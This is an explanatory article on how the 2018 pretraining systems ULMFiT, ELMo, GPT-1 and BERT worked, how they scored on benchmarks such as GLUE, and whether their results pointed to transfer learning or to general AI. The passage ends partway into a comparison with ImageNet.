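# How the 2018 language-model pretraining results were interpreted: transfer learning or a path to general AI

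## Language models before 2018 and three claims about pretraining

In 2018 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, published ULMFiT, ELMo, GPT-1 and BERT, four systems built in much the same way. For each system, they trained a neural network to predict words in a large body of ordinary text, then reused what it had learned for other tasks, such as answering questions or sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The systems beat software that other teams had designed for a single task. Most people saw a better way to build language software, and a very few saw a possible path to general artificial intelligence.

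### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns probabilities to text. The usual kind works one word at a time: given the words so far, it outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary that could come next. Here is "The dog barked loudly", with invented numbers:

| Words so far | Next word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | The | 0.06 |
| The | dog | 0.002 |
| The dog | barked | 0.05 |
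| The dog barked | loudly | 0.1 |

Multiplying the four gives the probability of the whole sentence, 0.0000006. The ELMo paper, by Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), *Deep contextualized word representations*, has the general formula:

$$p(t_1, \ldots, t_N) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} p(t_k \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1})$$

During training, a program runs the network over real text and adjusts the network's parameters so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the next word is already in it. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of its probability. For "loudly" the penalty is 2.3 at a probability of 0.1, and it would drop to 0.9 if the probability rose to 0.4. Researchers usually report the average penalty as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The toy sentence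 has a perplexity of 36, and ELMo's language model reached 39.7 on a standard corpus.

Learning to predict words may teach a network more than which words tend to go together, because almost any knowledge helps with the prediction. Christopher Manning of Stanford made this argument in a 2022 essay, *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, giving grammar, connotation and facts about the world as examples. In 2018, how much of this knowledge a network picks up was still an open question.

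### Word vectors

Before 2018, most systems used only one product of this kind of training, a list of numbers for each word called a word vector. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, the best-known tool for making these vectors. Word2vec removed the hidden layer that made neural language models slow and kept a very simple predictor. One version predicts a word from the four words before it and the four after, and the other predicts the neighbours from the word. After training, users discard the predictor and keep the vectors.

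Word2vec gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, and adding and subtracting these vectors captures some relations between words. For example, the vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is closest to the vector for "Queen". Training on 1.6 billion words took less than a day. GloVe, which followed in 2014, gets comparable vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other.

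Word vectors have two limits. First, each word gets a single vector whatever the sentence, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money share one list of numbers. Second, and more important for what came next, word vectors fill only the bottom layer of a neural network. Everything above it, including whatever combines words into the meaning of a sentence, started from random numbers and had to learn from the examples for the task at hand. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, the ULMFiT paper, describe the technique as one that "only targets a model's first layer" and add that most of the best systems used it.

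### Recurrent networks and the Transformer

The layers above the word vectors were often a recurrent network, which processes a text in order and keeps a running summary in a vector called the hidden state. At each word, it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the new word. The popular kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which has gates that control what the summary keeps. Both ULMFiT and ELMo use it. Recurrent networks are slow because the state at word 500 depends on the state at word 499, which depends on the state at word 498, and so on. A recent tutorial, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), explains that training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and that these steps cannot be divided among extra processors.

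The Transformer, which GPT-1 and BERT use, does away with the chain. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept only a mechanism called attention. Each position in the text produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network compares one position's query with every position's key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

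$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Any word can therefore draw directly on any other, however far away, and the network handles all positions of a training text at once. Word order would get lost, so the network adds a code for each position to the word vectors. The price is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues were working on translation, where their large model set a new English-to-French record for a single model after 3.5 days on eight graphics processors. For anyone who later wanted to train on far more text, the parallelism was the attraction.

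### Labelled data and benchmarks

Labelled data are examples that come with the right answer, normally supplied by people, and they are expensive. Devlin and Chang (2018) point out in *Open Sourcing BERT* that most datasets for a particular language task hold a few thousand or a few hundred thousand labelled examples, while neural networks keep improving with millions or billions. Pretraining means training a model on a large body of text before giving it any particular task. The practical case for it is that unlabelled text is nearly free. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the pretrained model on the labelled examples.

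Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with a score. One kind of question matters a good deal for the disputes of 2018. In natural language inference, the system gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. A pair from the Stanford corpus that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*:

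- Premise: "A soccer game with multiple males playing."
- Hypothesis: "Some men are playing a sport."
- Label: entailment.

The corpus has 570,152 such pairs. About 2,500 paid workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave these examples: "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The workers therefore knew the label before they wrote each sentence, which later caused problems.

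By 2018 there were many datasets like this, and a system could do well on one and badly on another. In April of that year, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing datasets and averaged a system's results into a single score.

| Dataset | What the system has to decide | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 |
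| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 |
| STS-B | How similar are these sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 |
| QQP | Do these two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? | 364,000 |
| MNLI | Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open? | 393,000 |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | 105,000 |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | 2,500 |
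| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow with the pronoun replaced by this noun? | 634 |

Teams upload their system's answers to the GLUE website, and the correct labels for some of the datasets have never been public. The benchmark's stated aim was general language understanding. Wang and colleagues deliberately included tasks with little training data, expecting that a system would need knowledge from elsewhere to do well on them. GLUE is therefore a good test of transfer. It is narrower than its name suggests, though, because every item is a judgement about one sentence or a pair of sentences, and none requires a system to write a paragraph or hold a conversation.

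### Forerunners, 2015 to 2017

Researchers had pretrained whole networks, not just the bottom layer, before 2018. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) pretrained an LSTM on unlabelled text and then trained it further on labelled documents. They tried two pretraining tasks, predicting the next word and encoding a text as a single vector from which to reproduce it. On a set of film reviews, an LSTM got 13.5% wrong when it started from random numbers and 10.0% wrong when it started from word2vec vectors. Pretraining by next-word prediction lowered the error to 7.64% (the figure in their table; the running text has 8.98%), and pretraining by reproduction lowered it to 7.24%. Dai and Le suspected that next-word prediction did worse because it taught the network only to predict the next few words. Howard and Ruder later criticized the method for needing millions of documents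 from the same domain to work well.

In *Learned in Translation*, McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) trained an LSTM to translate English into German. They then fed its internal vectors, called CoVe, to models for other tasks alongside the usual word vectors. More translation data generally gave better results on those tasks. But training on translation requires pairs of matching sentences, and their largest dataset had about 7 million pairs, a small amount compared with all the plain text available.

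The most direct forerunner of GPT-1 came from OpenAI, an AI research company in San Francisco. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, roughly one character. They found a single unit whose value tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the training used no sentiment labels. A simple classifier on top of the network reached 91.8% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, where the previous best was 90.2%.

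In *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), which announced the work, OpenAI guessed that the effect was "a general property of certain large neural networks" that learn to predict what comes next. Two results in the paper point the other way. On reviews of businesses, multiplying the labelled examples by ten thousand raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point, which the researchers called a "capacity ceiling". The network also did poorly on sentences describing pictures. Neither result rules out the guess, because the network had been trained only on product reviews and stayed fixed as labels were added. The obvious next experiment was to train a bigger model on more varied text.

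### The four releases

Howard at the University of San Francisco and Ruder in Ireland released ULMFiT in January 2018. ELMo followed in February, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington. OpenAI announced GPT-1 on June 11 with the paper *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues. Google's BERT, by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), appeared in October, and its code followed on November 2. ELMo supplies vectors to a separate system for each task, while the other three fine-tune the pretrained network itself. BERT predicts words hidden at random within a text, while the others predict the next word or, running backwards, the previous one.

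### What the results could mean

On the transfer reading, pretraining gives a network a better starting point for language tasks. This is easy to test by training two copies of a network on the same labelled examples, one starting from pretrained parameters and the other from random ones. The reading is right if, on many different tasks, the pretrained copy scores higher or gets the same score from fewer labels, regardless of how either copy arrives at its answers. Howard and Ruder ran this comparison on film reviews. With 100 labelled reviews, their pretrained model matched one trained from scratch on ten times as many. When they added 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled reviews.

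If the claim is that pretraining leads to real language understanding, it matters a lot how the model gets its answers. A high score supports the claim only if a model could not get it without the skill being tested. One check is to delete the premise from an inference question. If a model still picks the right label, the question was not testing inference. Another is to reword the questions or take them from an unfamiliar source, and see whether the score holds. In its announcement of GPT-1, OpenAI listed "still brittle generalization" among the drawbacks and warned that books and web pages give an incomplete and sometimes wrong picture of the world. No score will persuade someone who thinks understanding requires contact with the world beyond text, while quite modest scores will persuade Manning, who thinks meaning comes in degrees. Part of this disagreement is about what the word "understanding"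 means, which experiments cannot settle.

According to the general-capability reading, scaling up pretraining would keep adding abilities across tasks, leading towards general AI. OpenAI, the company that built GPT-1, published a Charter in April 2018 that defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines with real intelligence* (2018) described the goal as making machines smarter than people. A system that tops GLUE is still far from meeting OpenAI's definition. The general-capability reading is a claim about where a trend leads, so a single good model is weak evidence for it. Better evidence would be a series of models, each trained with more text and computing power, whose abilities keep growing.

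The strongest evidence for this reading would be abilities nobody trained for. A model performs a task zero-shot when it has had no labelled examples of it. OpenAI tested this with GPT-1 by adding the word "very" after a sentence from a film review and checking whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. The more probable word was correct about 80% of the time. A similar method for question answering did worse than crude word matching, so in June 2018 there was little evidence of this kind. A curve that flattened, or gains limited to tasks resembling the pretraining text, would count against the reading.

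A person can hold one of these positions without holding the others. For example, one can expect abilities to keep growing with scale and not care whether they amount to real understanding. It was more common to accept only the transfer reading, as Sebastian Ruder, co-author of ULMFiT, did. He had called language modelling the ideal task to transfer from, and he had results to support this. But in *A Review of the Neural History of Natural Language Processing*, a 2018 blog post, he wrote that raw text alone "likely will not be enough" if the goal is real understanding of language, and that the field would need new methods and models. The post does not discuss general AI, but a researcher who expects language alone to require new methods would not expect a larger ULMFiT to outperform people at most kinds of work.

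## How ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT-1 and BERT reuse a pretrained model

With ELMo, researchers freeze the pretrained network's parameters and train a separate model on the vectors the network produces, an approach known as feature extraction. With ULMFiT, GPT-1 and BERT, they add a small output layer to the pretrained network and fine-tune the whole network.

In the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". A model for this task must take in two sentences and output one of three labels: entailment, contradiction or neutral. Next-word prediction does not teach a network these labels.

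### ELMo

ELMo's language model has two halves. One LSTM reads a sentence from left to right and predicts each next word, and another reads from right to left and predicts each previous word. Training maximises the sum of the two log-probabilities:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(\log p(t_k\mid t_1,\ldots,t_{k-1})+\log p(t_k\mid t_{k+1},\ldots,t_N)\Big)$$

ELMo was trained on about 800 million words of news, with ten passes through the text. The sentences in this corpus are in random order, so the model could not learn how one sentence leads to the next. AllenNLP, the Allen Institute's software project for language research, lists the released model at 93.6 million parameters.

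For each word, the model produces three vectors. The bottom one depends only on the word's spelling. The other two come from the two LSTM layers, with the left-to-right and right-to-left states joined end to end, and these change with the sentence. ELMo blends the three into one:

$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k^{task}=\gamma^{task}\sum_{j=0}^{L}s_j^{task}\,\mathbf{h}_{k,j}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{k,j}$ is the vector for word $k$ at layer $j$, and $L$ is 2. The weights $s_j$ are positive and add up to one, and $\gamma$ scales the result. The task model learns the three weights and $\gamma$ along with its own parameters.

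Blending helps because the layers are good at slightly different things. When Peters and colleagues tested the LSTM layers separately, the lower one was better at identifying parts of speech (97.3% against 96.8%) and the upper one at telling apart the senses of a word (69.0 against 67.4). The vectors also help distinguish the senses of ambiguous words like "bank". In GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "play" are mostly sports words such as "game" and "football". With ELMo, the "play" in a sentence about a Broadway production is closest to the "play" in another sentence about actors.

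To label the soccer pair, Peters and colleagues took an existing inference model called ESIM and attached an ELMo vector to the ordinary word vector for each word. They left the rest of ESIM's design unchanged. An LSTM reads each sentence, an attention layer compares every word of the premise with every word of the hypothesis (so that "males" can line up with "men"), a second LSTM processes the comparisons, and an output layer picks a label. ESIM does all the work of comparing the two sentences, and apart from its word vectors it starts from random numbers.

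The other tasks each had a different model underneath. The scores below are percentages or close relatives of percentages, and higher is better.

| Task | Best earlier single model | Same model without ELMo | With ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: find the answer in a Wikipedia passage | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| SNLI: the Stanford inference pairs | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Semantic roles: who did what to whom | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
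| Coreference: which phrases refer to the same thing | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Names in news stories | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 |

Peters and colleagues counted this as a record on all six tasks. The inference record is narrow, since the model with ELMo scored 88.7 against an old best of 88.6, and its score varied by 0.17 between training runs. The comparison with and without ELMo is more persuasive, because only ELMo changes and the score rises on every task. ELMo also reduced the need for labeled examples. On semantic role labeling, a model with ELMo and 1% of the training examples did about as well as one without ELMo and 10%.

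Peters and colleagues froze the language model, but for most tasks they first trained it for one more pass over the task's own text, without the labels. Photo captions are not much like news, and this pass cut the perplexity on the Stanford pairs from 72.1 to 16.8. On the development set, the held-out examples that researchers use while making design choices, ESIM scored 88.1 alone, 88.9 with the original ELMo and 89.5 with the adapted one. The extra pass therefore accounted for nearly half of the gain.

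### ULMFiT

Howard and Ruder objected that methods like ELMo still train the main model from scratch. In ULMFiT there is no separate main model. The language model is a plain LSTM with three layers and no attention, pretrained on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, or 103 million words, about an eighth of ELMo's text. It becomes a classifier in three stages:

1. Train the network to predict the next word on Wikipedia.
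2. Continue the same training on the text of the task, such as film reviews, ignoring the labels.
3. Add two new layers on top and train on the labels.

The third stage risks catastrophic forgetting. The new layers start out random, so the first weight updates are large and nearly meaningless, and they can erase what the layers below have learned. Most of the paper is about how to prevent this.

One of the remedies is to give each layer its own learning rate, which is the size of the step that training takes when it corrects a parameter. Lower layers hold more general knowledge and should move less. With $\theta^l$ for the parameters of layer $l$ and $J$ for the penalty that training tries to reduce, the update is:

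$$\theta_t^l=\theta_{t-1}^l-\eta^l\,\nabla_{\theta^l}J(\theta),\qquad \eta^{l-1}=\frac{\eta^l}{2.6}$$

Each layer's learning rate is the rate of the layer above it divided by 2.6, so if the top layer has a rate of 0.01, the next two have rates of 0.0038 and 0.0015. Howard and Ruder chose 2.6 because they found that it worked, not on theoretical grounds. The second stage also uses layer-wise rates, along with a schedule that raises all the rates quickly over the first tenth of training and then lowers them slowly.

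Gradual unfreezing applies only to the third stage. At first, only the last layer trains. After each pass through the data, the next layer down starts training too, until the whole network is training.

On film reviews, a classifier trained from scratch got 9.93% of validation examples wrong. Fine-tuning the entire pretrained network at once reduced the error rate to 6.87%, and using all the remedies together reduced it to 5.00%. On a small dataset of questions in six categories, training only the last layer, which was standard practice with image networks, got 16.09% wrong, compared with 13.36% for training from scratch.

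Two further tests separate the effect of Wikipedia from the effect of the task's own text:

| Validation error (%) | Film reviews | Question types |
|---|---|---|
| No Wikipedia pretraining | 5.63 | 10.67 |
| No second stage | 6.99 | 6.38 |
| All three stages | 5.00 | 5.69 |

In ULMFiT, further language-model training on the task's own text mattered more than pretraining on Wikipedia when the task had some 22,000 film reviews, but Wikipedia pretraining accounted for most of the improvement when it had about 5,000 short questions. General pretraining therefore helps most when the task supplies little text, which fits the transfer-learning interpretation well.

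ULMFiT beat the previous best on all six datasets that Howard and Ruder tried. On film reviews, its test error was 4.6%, against 5.9% for the best earlier system. ULMFiT's figure comes from averaging the predictions of two networks, one reading forwards and one backwards, and a single network got 5.3%. The abstract reports error reductions of 18–24% "on the majority of datasets", but only three of the six reach that range, and the improvement in classifying questions by type is not statistically significant. As with film reviews, ULMFiT needed fewer labels to sort news articles by topic. With 100 labelled examples, it matched training from scratch on 20 times as many, or 50 times as many when it also trained on 100,000 unlabelled articles.

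Although ULMFiT's name includes the word "universal", all six datasets used to evaluate it require classifying a single text. Howard and Ruder did not test it on sentence pairs like the soccer example, and they thought entailment "may require novel ways to pretrain and fine-tune". The obvious approach would be to append the hypothesis to the premise and classify the combined text using three labels.

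### GPT-1

OpenAI did this with a Transformer instead of an LSTM. GPT-1 has 12 layers and represents each position in the text as a vector of 768 numbers. It processes up to 512 tokens at a time, where a token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. OpenAI pretrained it on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance or fantasy. Radford and colleagues chose books for their long unbroken stretches of prose, which ELMo's shuffled news sentences lacked.

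Pretraining is ordinary next-word prediction. The network adjusts its parameters $\Theta$ to maximise the log-probability of each token $u_i$ given up to $k$ tokens before it:

$$L_1(\mathcal{U})=\sum_i\log P(u_i\mid u_{i-k},\ldots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

For this to be a fair test, each position must attend only to itself and the positions to its left.

For the soccer pair, the input is a start marker, the premise, a delimiter, the hypothesis and an end marker, all in one row. When the network gets to "men" in the hypothesis, attention can reach straight back to "males" in the premise. The vector at the end marker can draw on both sentences, and fine-tuning multiplies that vector, $h_l^m$, by a new matrix $W_y$ to get a probability for each label:

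$$P(y\mid x^1,\ldots,x^m)=\mathrm{softmax}(h_l^m W_y)$$

With three labels, $W_y$ holds 768 × 3 = 2,304 numbers. These and the marker vectors are the only parts that start from random values. GPT-1 needs a few thousand new parameters and a way to arrange the input text, whereas ELMo needed ESIM, which has two LSTMs and an attention layer.

In similarity tasks, the two sentences have no natural order, so the network processes them in both orders and adds the results. For a multiple-choice question, it processes the passage and question once with each answer to produce a score, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

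If $L_2$ is the log-probability of the correct labels, the full fine-tuning objective on a labelled dataset $\mathcal{C}$ is:

$$L_3(\mathcal{C})=L_2(\mathcal{C})+\lambda L_1(\mathcal{C}),\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

While GPT-1 learns a task's labels, it also continues to predict the next words in the task's text. Radford and colleagues write that this extra objective improves generalisation and speeds up training, but in their ablation, an experiment that removes one part at a time, the average over eight GLUE tasks was 74.7 with it and 75.0 without. The objective helped on the large inference datasets and hurt on grammaticality, sentiment and two of the similarity datasets.

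Pretraining mattered far more. Without it, the same Transformer averaged 59.9. A pretrained LSTM in the same framework averaged 69.1, but on MNLI, the largest inference set in GLUE, it scored 73.7, below the 75.7 of the Transformer without pretraining. The LSTM had only one layer, so its scores don't show how ULMFiT would have done, but Howard and Ruder seem to have been right to be wary of sentence-pair tasks.

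GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 datasets. On the Stanford pairs, it scored 89.9, against 89.3 for a team of five ESIM models with ELMo. The biggest jumps were in judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), from 35.0 to 45.4, and in choosing the right ending for a short story, from 77.6 to 86.5. It lost on the other three datasets:

| Dataset | Earlier best | GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 61.7 | 56.0 |
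| MRPC (same meaning or not) | 86.0 | 82.3 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 93.2 | 91.3 |

The earlier record on MRPC was held by a 2013 method, and the one on SST-2 by a byte-level network from a 2017 paper that Radford co-wrote. On RTE, which has only about 2,500 training examples, the best result came from an LSTM trained on several tasks at once. Radford and colleagues suggested that GPT-1 would probably benefit from this kind of training too, but they had not tried it. RTE has two possible answers, so GPT-1's 56% was not far above guessing, and the Transformer with no pretraining scored 53.8%. The 2,500 examples were not enough for GPT-1 to apply whatever it had learned about entailment from 7,000 books.

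### BERT

Devlin and colleagues thought GPT-1's main weakness was that it reads in only one direction. When GPT-1 predicts the second word of "Some men are playing a sport", it can use only "Some", although the rest of the sentence narrows down the possibilities a lot. ELMo reads in both directions, but its two halves are trained separately and only their outputs are combined.

Next-word prediction doesn't work as a training task when the network uses the words on both sides of each position. After one layer, a word's neighbours hold information about it, so the next layer could read off the answer. BERT is therefore trained to predict the original tokens at only 15% of positions, chosen at random. Of these tokens, 80% are hidden by a blank, 10% are replaced with a random token, and 10% are left unchanged.

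The 10% rules exist because blanks never appear in real tasks, and a network that saw only blanks at the prediction positions might learn to build good vectors only for blanks. The rules made little difference to fine-tuning, where using blanks every time gave 84.3% on MNLI and the mixture gave 84.2%. They made more difference when Devlin and colleagues froze the network and used it the way ELMo is used. Using blanks every time then scored 94.0 at finding names, against 94.9 for the mixture.

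BERT has a second pretraining task, next-sentence prediction. The network receives two stretches of text and predicts whether the second followed the first in the corpus. In half the examples it did, and in the other half it comes from somewhere else in the corpus. The trained network is right 97–98% of the time, so the task cannot be very hard. But it has the same form as an inference question, since the network takes two texts as input and outputs one judgment about them.

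The soccer pair goes in much as it does with GPT-1: an opening marker, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and another separator. Each token also carries a learned vector that identifies which of the two sentences it belongs to. Attention runs both ways, so "males" can draw on "men" as well as the reverse. The final vector at the opening marker, $C$, goes to a new matrix $W$ with one row per label:

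$$P(y)=\mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T})$$

For the larger BERT, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers, $W$ adds 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 parameters. Finding an answer in a passage requires only two new vectors, one to score each word as the possible start of the answer and one to score it as the end. All the parameters train together, usually for three passes over the labelled data. Reproducing any result in the paper from the pretrained network takes at most an hour on one cloud TPU, Google's own chip for neural networks.

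BERT comes in two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, a size Devlin and colleagues chose to match GPT-1, and BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. Both were pretrained on BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia, which together contain 3.3 billion words.

The revised 2019 version of the BERT paper reports record results on eleven tasks. BERT-large scored 80.5 on the GLUE leaderboard, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1. On SQuAD, which tests question answering about a passage, ELMo had reached 85.8. A single BERT-large model scored 91.8 and an ensemble of seven scored 93.2, both after additional training on another question-answering dataset. Humans scored 91.2. On a harder version of SQuAD, in which some questions have no answer, BERT scored 83.1 and humans scored 89.5.

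Devlin and colleagues credit most of the gain over GPT-1 to the two new pretraining tasks. They tested this by retraining BERT-base with parts removed:

| Development-set score | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Without next-sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Also left-to-right only | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 77.8 |

Next-sentence prediction helps mainly on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Reading in both directions helps a great deal on MRPC and SQuAD and moderately on inference. The left-to-right version is close to GPT-1 trained on four times the text, and its MNLI score of 82.1 is the same as GPT-1's test score. The two scores come from different sets of examples, but they suggest that more text alone did little to improve inference in a model of this size.

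### Whether freezing matters

ELMo differs from the others in so many ways that one cannot tell from its scores whether freezing the network was a mistake. Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019) compared the two approaches directly in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*. Peters had led the work on ELMo, which freezes the network, and Ruder had co-written ULMFiT, which fine-tunes it. They tested ELMo and BERT-base both ways, frozen with a task-specific model on top and fine-tuned with as little on top as possible.

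| | ELMo frozen | ELMo fine-tuned | BERT-base frozen | BERT-base fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news | 91.7 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| MNLI | 79.6 | 76.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| MRPC | 76.0 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 84.8 |
| STS-B | 75.9 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 87.1 |

Whether the pretrained model is frozen or fine-tuned makes little difference on single-sentence tasks. On sentence-pair tasks, ELMo does better frozen, while BERT does as well or better fine-tuned. Peters, Ruder and Smith suggest that BERT needs less adjusting because its next-sentence pretraining task resembles the similarity tasks, and that ELMo's LSTM, which takes in one word at a time, has trouble relating two sentences to each other. When they fine-tuned ELMo, they had to add an attention layer between the sentences, and without it the development score on STS-B fell from 80.2 to 38.5. They also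 found ELMo hard to fine-tune at first, so some of its deficit may be due to the training settings.

Fine-tuning was not the breakthrough by itself, because it worked on sentence pairs only when the pretrained network could already compare one sentence with another, as a Transformer can in every layer.

### Size, cost and scores side by side

OpenAI trained GPT-1 for a month on eight graphics processors (GPUs), which it converts to 0.96 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. The table's estimates for BERT come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Manning's 2020 lecture slides, *More on Contextual Word Representations and Pretraining*, give the chip-days for ULMFiT, ELMo, GPT-1 and BERT-large.

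| | ULMFiT | ELMo | GPT-1 | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | January 2018 | February 2018 | June 2018 | October 2018 | October 2018 |
| Network | LSTM, 3 layers | Two-way LSTM, 2 layers | Transformer, 12 layers | Transformer, 12 layers | Transformer, 24 layers |
| Parameters | not stated | 93.6 million | about 117 million | 110 million | 340 million |
| Words of text | 103 million | 800 million | 800 million | 3.3 billion | 3.3 billion |
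| Chip-days | 1 GPU | 42 GPU | 240 GPU | 64 TPU | 256 TPU |
| Petaflop/s-days | – | – | 0.96 | 1.89 | 6.16 |

The compute figures are rough. Manning equates BERT-large's 256 TPU-days with 320–560 GPU-days, around ten times ELMo's 42, but another of his slides gives a ratio of 60. The amount of compute in a GPU-day depends on the GPU, so the ratio of 60 is probably the better guide. The BERT estimates in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* assume 250 billion tokens of training, while Devlin and colleagues describe a million batches of at most 128,000 tokens, or 128 billion in total. Using the lower count, BERT-base took about as much compute to train as GPT-1, and BERT-large about three times as much.

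ULMFiT has no GLUE scores. For the others, Devlin and colleagues give these test results, where "ELMo" means the GLUE team's own model with ELMo vectors:

| Task | Best before GPT-1 | ELMo | GPT-1 | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 80.6 | 76.4 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| QQP | 66.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| QNLI | 82.3 | 79.8 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| SST-2 | 93.2 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
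| CoLA | 35.0 | 36.0 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| STS-B | 81.0 | 73.3 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| MRPC | 86.0 | 84.9 | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| RTE | 61.7 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Average | 74.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

In this table, GPT-1 scores below the earlier best on STS-B, although OpenAI reported an improvement. The results differ because Devlin and colleagues use a different correlation measure. ELMo can also score higher than its column shows when a better model is built on top of it. Peters, Ruder and Smith got 79.6 on MNLI using ESIM, compared with 76.4 in the table.

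BERT-base is about the same size as GPT-1, but it beats the earlier best on all three datasets where GPT-1 had lost. The rise in scores from left to right may not be due to scale alone, because the training text, architecture and training task also changed. In *On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models*, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2020) concluded that published results like these were not enough to fully separate the contributions of architecture, text and computing power. Comparing BERT-base with BERT-large gives a clearer view of the effect of size, since both use the same text and method. Devlin and colleagues also trained a series of smaller BERTs to study that effect directly.

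### One task per copy

Despite the talk of general language understanding, each score in the GPT-1 and BERT columns came from a different fine-tuned copy of the pretrained model. BERT's entry on the GLUE leaderboard used eight copies, each trained separately from the same starting point, for eight of the nine datasets. On the ninth, WNLI, every trained system until then had done worse than always giving the most common answer, so Devlin and colleagues submitted that answer for every example.

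A copy of BERT trained to label the soccer pair outputs only three probabilities, for entailment, contradiction and neither, even when its input is a film review. To classify the review as positive or negative, an engineer has to go back to the pretrained network, attach a new output layer and train again on labelled reviews. The same is true of ULMFiT and GPT-1, and of ESIM with ELMo vectors, which is an inference model from the start.

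Adapting a pretrained network is an easy way to build models for single tasks, which most users of language software wanted in 2018. The scores everyone compared therefore measured the network only after it had been adapted to one task. Of the four papers, only the GPT-1 paper tested the pretrained network on whole tasks without labelled examples, in a handful of zero-shot tests.

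## The comparison with ImageNet

When GPT-1 appeared, computer vision researchers had been adapting pretrained networks to new tasks for about five years. Most of them started from a network trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. In July 2018, Sebastian Ruder published *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* in the online magazine The Gradient. He argued for the transfer-learning interpretation, predicting that natural language processing (NLP) was about to adopt pretrained networks as computer vision had. Ruder had co-written ULMFiT, so he was also arguing for his own work.

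### What ImageNet did for computer vision

ImageNet holds 14,197,122 photographs, sorted into 21,841 categories from WordNet, a database of English words. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how online workers checked the labels and how the collection led to a yearly contest, which began in 2010. The contest used 1,000 of the categories and more than a million images, compared with 20 categories and about 20,000 images in an older contest, PASCAL VOC.

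The usual score is top-5 error. A program gives five guesses for each photograph, and it gets the photograph wrong if the right label is not among them. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winners' errors:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | a system without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

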